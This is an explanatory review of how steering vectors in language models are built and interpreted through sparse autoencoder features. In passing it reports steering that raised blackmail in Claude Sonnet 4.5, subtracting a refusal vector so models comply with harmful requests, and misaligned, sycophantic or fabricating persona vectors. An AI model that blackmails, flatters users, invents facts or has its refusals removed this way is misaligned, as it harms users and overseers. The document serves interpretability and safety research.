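# Explaining steering vectors through sparse autoencoder features and the model parts that read them

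## What are steering vectors, sparse features and downstream readers?

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's internal activations as it runs, to change its behavior without changing the prompt or the model's weights. Steering vectors can make a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, flatter its users more or less, or write in a different mood. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how strengthening a "desperation" vector or suppressing a "calm" one in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more likely to resort to blackmail.

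Building a steering vector takes a few hundred prompts and a subtraction. Explaining its effect is harder, and researchers have tried two approaches. The first is to write the vector as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, which are simpler directions that people can name. The second is to follow the vector through the model and record which later parts respond to it.

### Inside a language model

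Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (3,072 of them in the small model Llama 3.2 3B). The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). None of these parts overwrites the vector at a token position; each computes something and adds the result. Interpretability researchers call the running vector the residual stream. They say that a part "reads from" the stream when it takes the stream as input, and "writes to" it when it adds its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, put one layer into two equations. In simplified notation, with $h_i$ for the stream at token position $i$, they are

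$$h_i^{\text{mid}} = h_i + \sum_k \text{head}_k(h_1, \dots, h_i), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = h_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(h_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. Since each step is an addition, the final stream is the sum of what all the earlier parts added. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this to split the token scores into one contribution per part. Steering relies on the same property, since the added vector is one more term in the sum and every later layer receives it with the rest of the stream.

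An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. Its output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, h_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{h_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, h_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the head's internal width and the softmax function makes the weights $a_{ij}$ positive and lets them add up to one. The comparison through $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), and it determines where the head looks. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is the OV circuit ("output" and "value"), and it determines what the head copies from there. In an example that Sawant and Krejčí give, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The QK circuit of a suitable head puts its weight on the token after the first "Aunt", and the OV circuit copies "Sally" forward. A steering vector can therefore change a head's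 output in two ways, by shifting the weights or by changing the material that the head copies.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the neuron activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix. Most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated inputs, which makes it hard to explain the layer neuron by neuron. The usual explanation for this mixing is superposition, which means that the model represents far more concepts than it has neurons and so has to store them as directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

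### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write angrily. The researcher collects positive prompts, such as "a driver is angry" and "a nurse is angry", and negative prompts with "calm" in place of "angry". The next step is to run every prompt through the model, record the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

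$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{q \in N} h(q),$$

with $P$ for the positive and $N$ for the negative prompts. The result is a mean-difference vector; many papers say "difference-in-means". An older recipe subtracts the activations for a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate", but Sawant and Krejčí note that vectors of that kind often fail in other contexts. Averaging over many pairs washes out the accidents of any one of them.

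To steer, the researcher adds the vector back at the chosen layer while the model generates text:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should push the text towards anger and a negative one towards calm. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, made a refusal vector this way from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding it at every token position made three open models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The best layer, found by trial, was the 15th in Gemma 2 2B, the 12th in Llama 3.2 3B and the 20th in Qwen 3 8B. The strength also has to be found by trial, because a large $\alpha$ pushes the activations out of their normal range and makes the text incoherent.

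Suppose each activation has three numbers, and their averages are (40, 5, 3) on the angry prompts and (40, 1, 1) on the calm ones. Subtracting the calm average from the angry one gives $v$ = (0, 4, 2). The first number is by far the largest, but it cancels because it is the same in both averages. Real activations also contain parts that are present whatever the prompt, which Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) call default components in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Now suppose the second number represents anger and the third represents exclamation marks, which the researcher happened to put in more of the angry prompts. Then $v$ contains four parts anger and two parts exclamation marks, and steering with it adds both.

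### Why the label does not reveal the contents

The label "anger" on such a vector names the concept its maker meant to capture, but the vector reflects every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual differences as length, syntax, wording, answer format and the framing of the task. For example, to make a "formality" vector, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts an instruction to draft a professional email about quarterly performance with an instruction to text a friend about how the quarter went. Besides formality, these instructions differ in medium, audience and probably the length of the expected answer.

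The two sides of a pair can be matched more closely. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) puts 100 subjects into one template, so that the two sides differ by a single word, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Wang and colleagues build vectors from lists of clue words and discard any pair of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. But swapping one word for its opposite can't capture behaviours like refusing a request or flattering a user, so the two sides have to differ in more.

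In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a stray difference to measure how much harm it can do. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and sorted the instructions into five topics. Then they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each steering vector as a mean difference, but subtracted the average over all concepts instead of the average over one negative set.

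The vectors from the skewed set pointed mostly in the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The steering score, which combines how well the output expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic direction from the vectors, the score rose to 0.583, so the topic had caused the drop. A careful prompt writer would not allow a 90% skew, but a user without topic labels could not have detected the problem from the finished vector.

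Better matching would not remove every mixture, because some concepts are themselves mixtures. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) made an "unsafe" vector by subtracting activations on safe exchanges from those on unsafe ones. They expected it to make models more willing to help with harmful requests, but in three of four cases (two models, two layers each), steering left compliance unchanged or reduced it. They attribute this to the vector containing refusal as well as topics such as explosives and hacking, with the refusal working against the intended effect. Consistent with this, compliance rose in both models when they removed a refusal direction from the vector at the earlier of the two layers. They also cite an older result in which a "happiness" vector made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

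These cases show one reason to decompose a steering vector, which is that someone who knows its components can remove the wrong ones. Mayne and colleagues hope a decomposition might also explain why some behaviours are much easier to steer than others, and why attempts to combine several steering vectors have largely failed. Cheng and colleagues want to know which mechanisms a vector affects so that engineers can diagnose failures and judge how robust a steering method is. That matters most where steering is a safety measure. For example, a vector meant to make a model honest may do well on the prompts its makers tried because it makes answers sound cautious, but fail to stop the model from lying confidently.

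### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition is also the reason why nobody can read the ingredients off a vector's individual numbers. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations to undo this packing. It has two steps:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The input $x$ is an activation, for example the residual stream at one token position. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $f(x)$, perhaps 32 times as long, with one entry per feature. The decoder uses that list to compute $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

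Each feature has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The row acts as a detector, since the dot product of the row with $x$, plus a bias from $b_{\text{enc}}$, sets the feature's activation. The column is the direction that the feature writes, and all the columns together form the dictionary. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction between an encoder that detects and a decoder that generates. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. These names are guesses, and Ferrando and colleagues cite a warning that a unit's weak and strong activations can call for different interpretations.

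In the standard designs, feature activations are never negative. The function $\sigma$ is most often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A newer variant, JumpReLU, also zeroes any number below a threshold. These designs assume that a feature is either absent from a model's activation or present to some degree. For example, a sentence can be slightly or very angry, but it can't have less than zero anger. This assumption fits a difference between activations less well than it fits the activations themselves, which is part of the reason why, as Mayne and colleagues found, the encoder gives misleading results when researchers feed it a steering vector.

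Training balances two aims. In its simplest form it minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the reconstruction is from the original activation. The second penalizes the total feature activation, which drives most features to exactly zero on any given input. Researchers usually report this sparsity as the average number of active features per token. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter lists of active features, which are easier to read, but makes the reconstruction worse.

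The part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct affects the model's predictions. Ferrando and colleagues cite an estimate that this part makes up 1 to 15% of the variance in activations, and a finding that replacing activations with their reconstructions disturbs predictions much more than random noise does. *Steering LLMs?* adds that the features need not cover everything a model represents. A steering vector can therefore contain a concept that has no matching feature in the dictionary.

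### Tools for following a vector

Researchers who trace a vector through a model also use transcoders. A transcoder has the same two equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes, while an SAE's features describe what is present at one point in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) complicate this picture in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In the 13 public transcoders they examined, a substantial share of the features active in late layers closely match single MLP neurons, and the other features vary more from one training run to the next.

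Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures how much the output changes. If a patch from a second prompt flips the answer from "Italy" to "France", the patched part carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts. For steering, Cheng and colleagues run the same prompt twice, once with the steering vector and once without.

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the matrix that normally produces the token scores, to show which output words the vector favours. It fails often enough to matter here. For one refusal vector in Gemma 2 2B, Cheng and colleagues found "disambiguazione" and "httphttps" among the top words, although the vector does steer refusal.

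### Contents and readers

It is possible now to state exactly what an explanation of a steering vector would have to provide. To say what is in the vector means finding coefficients $c_i$ such that

$$v \approx \sum_i c_i\, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are the feature directions in the dictionary. The equation has no single solution. A dictionary holds many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so very different sets of coefficients can add up to the same vector, and a method has to choose among them, normally by preferring few features. It also has to decide whether a coefficient may be negative. In the anger example, a natural description would have a positive coefficient for anger and a negative one for calm.

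A reader of a steering vector is a later feature, attention head or MLP layer whose output changes because the vector was added. A complete list of the vector's contents would not identify its readers. If a head's OV matrix maps some component of the vector to zero, the head copies none of that component, however large its coefficient, while another head may amplify a component with a small coefficient. Cheng and colleagues therefore compute what each head's OV circuit writes when it receives the steering vector alone, and they call the result a steering value vector.

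Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) took up both problems in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They studied task vectors, which come from prompts with a few worked examples ("hot → cold, big → small") and make a model do the same task, in this case giving antonyms, without seeing any examples. They first wrote each vector as a short sum of SAE features, including features for carrying out the task. Then they traced the attention heads and MLP layers that connect those features to others, earlier in the prompt, that respond when a task has just been completed. Their trace runs backwards, from the vector's features to what produces them in an ordinary prompt. A steering vector is added by a researcher, so no earlier computation in the model produces it, and the tracing has to go forwards.

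## What appears when a steering vector is matched against dictionary features?

The quickest way to interpret a steering vector is to check which features it matches in an existing sparse autoencoder for the same layer. In April 2024, Google DeepMind researchers Conmy and Nanda, in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, reported an early attempt on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They examined two steering vectors, one for anger and one for weddings, from the blog post that introduced the steering technique.

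Conmy and Nanda's autoencoder had 131,072 features, of which about 60 were active at once. Most of the features were dead, meaning they almost never became active, and Conmy and Nanda did not think it was a particularly good autoencoder. It still preserved most of the information the model uses to predict the next token. Replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from 2.88 to 3.06, while setting the activations to zero raised it above 10.

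Conmy and Nanda judged each steering vector by two measures. They counted the share of generated texts that contained a word from a target list, such as wedding vocabulary. They also measured the model's loss on ordinary text while the vector was added, which shows how much the vector damages the model. Both usually rise with steering strength, so they varied the strength and compared the vectors' shares of texts with target words at equal loss.

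### One feature for anger

The anger vector is the difference between GPT-2 XL's activations on "Anger" and on "Calm" just before layer 20. The original post added it to prompts beginning "I think you're". Conmy and Nanda looked at which features were active on the token "ger" in the positive prompt, where GPT-2 splits "Anger" into "An" and "ger", rather than putting the difference itself through the encoder. The strongest feature supplied 16% of the summed feature activation on that token. The texts that activated it most and the output words it favoured both showed that it was a feature for anger.

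Adding only this feature's direction steered better than adding the full vector on both measures. Three of the first four texts at the most effective strength contained a word from the anger list, such as "idiot". The fourth began "I think you're a fool", which contains no word on the list.

The label therefore correctly described the part of the vector that mattered, and the rest was unnecessary or harmful for this purpose. However, the strength that worked best was just over 30 times the feature's strength in the reconstruction of the word "Anger". Success at that strength shows that the direction can produce angry text, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at the levels found in ordinary text.

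*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) later found a similar concentration in speech. It compared how often each feature was active in emotional and neutral speech. Most were active about equally often in both, but a small group was far more active in the emotional speech. The six features chosen for anger were active in the angry condition and inactive in the matched neutral one.

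### Many features for weddings

The wedding vector was harder to read. It comes from subtracting the activations on "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those on "I talk about weddings constantly". This older recipe keeps a separate difference for every token position and adds the whole series to another prompt, such as "I went up to my friend". The negative sentence is longer, so the positive one needs spaces at the end to fill it up. After allowing for what the negative prompt cancels, Conmy and Nanda found these features, with the size of each one's contribution in brackets:

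| Token in the positive prompt | Strongest features |
|---|---|
| "talk" | the word "talk" (56) |
| "about" | the word "about" (43) |
| "weddings" | the word "wedding" or "weddings" (63); a second feature for the same words (37); plurals (25); a feature with no clear meaning (23); the second half of "Weddings" (14); words after a phrase like "talking about" (9.5) |
| "constantly" | the word "constantly" (31); similar adverbs such as "routinely" (18); words ending in "-ly" (14); a different feature for words after a phrase like "talking about" (13) |
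| padding space | spaces (64); a second feature for spaces (20); words after "talking" or "speaking" (10) |

Only a few of these features concern weddings. The largest contribution comes from the padding, which is there for a technical reason and is unrelated to the topic. Most of the other features respond to single words or word endings. Several are near-duplicates, a common effect called feature splitting, in which the autoencoder learns a handful of narrow features where a person would expect one.

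Almost every entry in the table is interpretable, but a vector built only from interpretable features steered much worse than the original. Conmy and Nanda built it by taking the autoencoder's reconstruction of the positive prompt, keeping only the features they could interpret, and rescaling the result.

That test removed the features without a clear meaning, the reconstruction error (the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct), and the whole negative prompt. In a second test, Conmy and Nanda removed only the reconstruction error, by passing both prompts through the autoencoder and subtracting one output from the other. The resulting vector was clearly worse than the original at medium strengths but slightly better at low and high ones. Losing the reconstruction error therefore did some harm, but it could not account for the whole failure.

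Much of the difference came from the negative prompt. Conmy and Nanda started with the ten strongest features at each position of the positive prompt, and steering improved drastically when they also subtracted the three or five strongest features that were active only on the negative prompt. The first three of these seemed to represent the word "constantly" at the end of the negative sentence. Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting "constantly" would make a model write about weddings. They suspected that the features affect the model in some unexpected way or that counting wedding words is too crude a measure. Someone who selected features by how well their names fit the label would have excluded these features.

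The list was more useful for deciding what to remove. Conmy and Nanda took the original vector and projected out the two features for spaces. For a feature direction $d$ of length 1, this means computing

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d,$$

which leaves no component of the vector along $d$. The cleaned vector steered better than the original. This use of a dictionary asks much less of it than rebuilding the vector does, because whatever the autoencoder can't name or reconstruct stays in place.

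### Ranking features by cosine similarity

Conmy and Nanda worked from the prompts behind a vector. A simpler method needs only the finished vector and the dictionary. It computes the cosine similarity between the vector $v$ and every feature direction $d_i$,

$$\cos(v, d_i) = \frac{v \cdot d_i}{\|v\|\,\|d_i\|},$$

and sorts the features from highest to lowest. The encoder, which misreads steering vectors, plays no part. A negative cosine is also informative, since it means that the vector points away from the feature.

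*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) applies the whole procedure to a difference between two models instead of two sets of prompts. It builds on the finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice, ran each trained model and its original on the same prompts, and took the difference between their average activations at the last token before the response. They then ranked 131,072 features by cosine similarity with this difference and kept the top 200. To interpret these features, they collected the texts that activated each one most, had a Claude model write descriptions, and steered with each feature while the model answered 32 two-option questions about right and wrong conduct.

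The difference would be labeled "misaligned". The top 200 features included ones for jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training), sarcasm, fictional villains, scams and deliberate nonsense. One feature responded to antonyms in general and to "AntiGPT" prompts, which ask a model to do the opposite of what it normally would. Some of the features also grew stronger in a Llama model trained on good medical advice, so the ranking probably picked up some effects of the extra training itself.

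The cosines were small, ranging from about 0.08 to 0.14 for the ten features singled out in each model. The square of a cosine gives the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the feature's direction, so even the best match accounts for only about 2%. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, and the best match among 131,072 random directions would reach about 0.07. This comparison is rough because real features are not random directions, but the lowest cosines among the ten features are not far above 0.07.

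However, a small cosine does not mean a small effect. Switching off the ten chosen features at a single layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers in both models, though not to zero, and the answers stayed coherent. A person picked these ten from the 200 with the help of the descriptions and steering tests, rather than simply taking the top of the ranking, so the result supports the whole procedure and not the ranking alone.

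### Character traits

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, ranked features for three character-trait vectors in Llama 3.1 8B: evil, hallucinating (making up facts) and sycophantic (flattering the user). They built the vectors using a recipe by Chen and colleagues, who call them persona vectors. Each is a mean-difference vector computed over responses to two sets of instructions, one telling the model to show the trait and the other to do the opposite. The dictionary came from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns a common set of features for two models, here Llama and Qwen3 8B.

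Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, studied the same three traits in Qwen 2.5 7B. They did not compare features with a vector. They divided each feature's average activation on the responses with the trait by its average on the opposite responses. Their main autoencoder learned from activations averaged over a whole response, so its features tend to describe style and conduct more than single words. The top of each list looks like this:

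| Trait | Highest cosines (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Highest activation ratios (Der and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | torture and sadism (0.35); manipulation and exploitation (0.31); prompts for bypassing safety measures (0.27) | insults and dismissive speech (326); playing an evil persona (269); instructions for harming others (228) |
| Hallucinating | formal or technical writing (0.26); corporate or legal language (0.26); numbered lists (0.26) | declining to predict uncertain events (45); rewritten news about conflict and crime (22); the model discussing its own training data (16) |
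| Sycophantic | emotional first-person language of narcissists (0.38); sarcasm (0.26); informal blog writing (0.24) | friendly farewells (76); praise at work (72); pep talks (65) |

The feature lists for "evil" fit their label best, but they also include features for jailbreaks and role-play, which appear under the other labels too. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's ranking, a feature for theatrical prose with introspective monologues is among the top ten for both the evil and the hallucinating vector, and they suggest that it may represent playing a role. Der and colleagues found one feature for jailbroken personas in the top ten for all three traits. A likely cause is that the method for building the vectors instructs the model to act out a trait it would not normally show. If so, the "sycophantic" vector partly represents playing along with an odd instruction.

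For hallucination, the features in the cosine list are mostly about register and layout, and almost none are about falsehood. A feature for satirical news ranks fifth. No feature stands out, as the first four cosines all lie between 0.248 and 0.259. Still, the vector works. When steered with it, Llama produced plausible but invented Nobel Prize winners. One reading is that the vector makes the model write in the confident, well-formatted manner of a reference work whether or not it has the facts, but the ranking can't test this. The other list is also puzzling, because its top feature, declining to make predictions, sounds like following the opposite instruction.

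The sycophancy results depend heavily on how the researchers posed the question. None of the descriptions of Jiralerspong and Bricken's top ten features mentions agreement or flattery, but Der and colleagues found a feature for compliments and flattery in sixth place. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* made its vector from multiple-choice answers and used gradient pursuit, an algorithm that picks dictionary features one at a time. It found features for answers, repeated phrases and the multiple-choice format. The models and dictionaries also differ, but this third set of features plainly reflects the format of the prompts.

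Der and colleagues applied their method to other traits, and some of the results could serve as warnings. For "quantitative", the top feature was asserting specific statistics with dubious sources, which suggests that asking this model for more numbers also produces more invented ones. For "concise", the top feature was a mixture of safety refusals and borderline harmful content. They acknowledge that some top features have no clear connection to the trait. Part of this noise may come from the ratio, because a feature that is almost inactive on the opposite responses can have a very large ratio while contributing little to the difference between the averages.

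Cosines measure that contribution, and for the three trait vectors they were well above chance. But even the feature with the highest cosine, 0.38, accounts for only 14% of its vector's squared length. Jiralerspong and Bricken conclude that no single feature captures any of these traits and that each is a combination of features. The ranking alone does not establish this, because a low maximum could also mean that the dictionary lacks a feature for the relevant concept.

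A further test supports their view. They took the shared features that best matched a Llama vector and averaged the same features' directions in Qwen, using the cosines as weights. Steering Qwen with the resulting vector made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The translated hallucination vector made Qwen invent Nobel laureates, as Llama had. The translated evil vector made Qwen's answers manipulative, whereas Llama's had been dark and nihilistic. The evidence consists of example responses, but it indicates that the top-ranked features together account for a good part of the behaviour.

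### Emotions

Researchers have also compared steering vectors with output words and with each other. In one such study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. Each emotion's vector is the average activation over its stories minus the average over all emotions. Because the vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, the researchers also removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral text.

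Sofroniew and colleagues then used the logit lens to see which words' scores each vector raised or lowered. The "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised those of "grief" and "tears". The words fit the labels closely but not perfectly. For example, the words that the "angry" vector suppressed most included "adventure" and a fragment of "postpone". They think that some unwanted differences between the sets of stories probably remain in the vectors.

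*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) compared 171 such vectors with each other. The cosine was 0.987 between "afraid" and "scared" and 0.977 between "joyful" and "happy". Features rank in nearly the same order for two vectors this close. For "afraid" and "scared", the cosines with any one feature can differ by at most 0.16, and for most features the difference must be far smaller. A label like "scared" is therefore more precise than the vector, since several other labels would fit it equally well.

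Vectors can also be close for reasons other than shared meaning. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computed emotion vectors in a speech model from recordings of ten speakers. To find out how high a cosine must be to count as a match, it built each vector twice, once from each half of the speakers. The two "angry" vectors had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, but "angry" had a cosine of 0.60 with "surprise" from the other half. For "happy", the corresponding figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Only "sad" was clearly distinct, with a cosine between its two vectors 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion. The emotions with tiny differences were also the ones whose vectors failed to produce the intended emotion in steering.

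The emotion vectors looked more alike when the same ten speakers contributed to all of them than when the vectors being compared came from separate halves of the speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity came from the shared voices, so the "angry" and "happy" vectors also contained information about who was speaking. This comparison didn't require a dictionary, but a similar check would help with feature rankings. If vectors made from two halves of the prompts have different top ten features, the ranking depends more on the prompts than on the concept.

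### What a cosine ranking leaves open

A ranking compares the vector with one feature at a time, so it doesn't give the amount of each feature needed to rebuild the vector. The vector in the earlier example has four parts anger and two parts exclamation marks. If these two directions are perpendicular, its cosine is 0.89 with anger and 0.45 with exclamation marks. If the dictionary also has a feature for shouting, which points partly towards both (0.8 along anger and 0.6 along exclamation marks), that feature has a cosine of 0.98 with the vector and ranks first, even though the vector was made without it. The squares of the three cosines add up to almost 2, so they can't be shares of one whole. Feature splitting creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the top ten features may be mostly variants of one concept.

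Cosine similarity is still better than some activation-based methods at finding features that steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared features with probe directions, which are trained to separate examples of a concept from other examples. The features closest to the probe direction generally also ranked highest on activation statistics. But some close features ranked low because they activated weakly, even though they could steer well.

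*symbol concept dissociation in sae steering*, a single-author case study, found a sharper split between the features that track a trait and those that match a vector that changes it. The author trained a Gemma 4 model to take on a personality from numbers in its instructions, such as 0.94 for neuroticism. Some features tracked that number with correlations of around 0.9, but steering with them had little effect. When features were ranked by similarity to a vector that did change the model's neuroticism, these had a median rank of 7,695, while features that distinguished anxious from calm text had a median rank of 70. The split is not general, since the features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with those in a refusal vector.

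The same author rebuilt the neuroticism vector from its largest components and measured how steeply the model's judged neuroticism rose with steering strength. The slope was 1.27 for the original vector, 0.88 for a sum of 8 features, 2.08 for 32 and 1.09 for 128. Going from 32 to 128 features nearly halved the effect, even though it should have brought the sum closer to the original vector. This is one trait in one model, but it resembles the anger result, where a single component outperformed the whole vector. Cosine measures a feature's share of the vector, which can differ from its share of the effect.

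The ten features that researchers usually list also leave out most of the vector. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) counted how many of a dictionary's 16,384 features make up five vectors for traits of AI agents, such as autonomy and persistence. Half of a vector's squared length took between 48 features (for autonomy) and 113 (for tool use). Reaching 95% took between 315 and 595, still a small part of the dictionary.

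Steering with these five vectors produced overlapping changes in behaviour, mostly in how readily the model acted on its own, even though their directions alone would suggest five separate effects. The vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, with no cosine above 0.086, so their effects must converge somewhere in the later layers.

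## Why does an autoencoder's encoder misread a steering vector?

In November 2024, Mayne and colleagues showed that putting a steering vector through an autoencoder's encoder, as if it were an ordinary activation, activates nearly the same features as putting in a vector of zeros. They found two causes. The encoder adds a bias that suits complete activations but not differences between them, and it can't give any feature a negative coefficient.

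### The corrigibility vector

Mayne and colleagues' main case was a vector for corrigibility, which is an AI system's willingness to let people correct or change it. They used 290 multiple-choice questions to make the vector and another 50 to test it. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that will make it less helpful to users who don't pay. Each question gives two prompts, one ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and the other in the letter of the alternative, with "A" and "B" assigned at random. They computed a mean-difference vector from the residual stream at that letter.

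The researchers used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. To choose a layer, they added each layer's vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how strongly the model preferred the letter of the corrigible answer on the test questions. The preference rose most steeply with strength at layer 14. The vector from this layer does steer the model, so a decomposition has a real effect to explain.

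The autoencoder came from a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). It has 16,384 features, of which 173 are active on an average token. It uses JumpReLU, with thresholds between 1.12 and 9.86.

### One bias too many

The fault follows from the encoder's formula. Write $z(x)$ for the numbers that go into the function $\sigma$, before it sets any of them to zero:

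$$z(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}.$$

For a difference $v = h_+ - h_-$ between a positive and a negative activation, this gives

$$z(v) = W_{\text{enc}}\,h_+ - W_{\text{enc}}\,h_- + b_{\text{enc}} = z(h_+) - z(h_-) + b_{\text{enc}}.$$

Both $z(h_+)$ and $z(h_-)$ include the bias, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The encoder adds the bias back when it encodes the steering vector $h_+ - h_-$. The same is true of a mean-difference vector, which uses averages instead of single activations.

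A feature with a bias of 20 whose input to $\sigma$ is −1 on both prompts is inactive on both. For the difference, however, its input is (−1) − (−1) + 20 = 20, so the encoder's output shows the feature as strongly active. A negative bias can instead hide a feature that does differ between the prompts.

The encoder's bias has more influence when the steering vector is short, because the vector's dot products with the encoder's rows are small while the bias keeps its full size. The two prompts in a corrigibility pair differ only in their final letter, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what those activations contain. Mayne and colleagues found that the resulting steering vector was shorter than every layer 14 activation they measured on 200,000 tokens of ordinary text.

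Encoding a vector of zeros demonstrated the bias's influence. The vector contains no features, so any activation must come from the bias. The table combines the five strongest features for each vector.

| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | 10.74 or less |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
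| 15471 | 11.35 or less | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Looking up the meaning of feature 4888 to learn about corrigibility would mean studying a property of the autoencoder, because the vector contributes only 95.04 − 89.06 = 5.98 to that feature's activation. If the vector were reversed, and so steered against corrigibility, the feature would still have an activation of about 83 and would probably still rank first.

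The steering vector did have some effect on the activations. Feature 12695 is not among the zero vector's top five, so the steering vector contributes at least 11.9 of its activation, more than it contributes to any other feature in the table. Subtracting the zero vector's activations would therefore rank these six features better, but it would not recover features hidden by a negative bias or any feature with a negative coefficient.

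### Default components

The bias on feature 4888 is large because activations on random text have, on average, a strongly negative dot product with this feature's encoder row. Mayne and colleagues give the bias as 86.20, which brings the sum of the two to around zero on ordinary text. (By the formula, the bias should equal the zero vector's activation of 89.06, but the small discrepancy does not affect the argument.) The other features' biases do the same, so the average input to $\sigma$ is close to zero for every feature.

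The biases offset the default components, which are present whatever the prompt. Mayne and colleagues take this idea from *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* by Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2024), who looked for directions that represent toxic language. Their model of an activation includes a direction that all prompts share in slightly different amounts. Subtracting non-toxic activations from toxic ones therefore leaves a little of that direction behind, which they projected out before interpreting the rest. In a mean-difference vector, averaging should make this remainder small compared with the original component.

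The training of Gemma Scope shows where the offset comes from. During training, the encoder first subtracts the decoder's bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from each activation. Afterwards, Lieberum and colleagues merge this step into the encoder's own bias, so that users don't need to carry it out. If $\tilde b$ is the encoder's bias during training, the published bias is

$$b_{\text{enc}} = \tilde b - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}.$$

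The decoder bias acts as a kind of centre for the activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, for an idealised autoencoder with a very large dictionary and perfect reconstruction, the best decoder bias is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The encoder subtracts this centre from its input, which makes sense for a complete activation. But subtracting the negative prompts' activations has already removed the centre from a steering vector, so the encoder removes it a second time.

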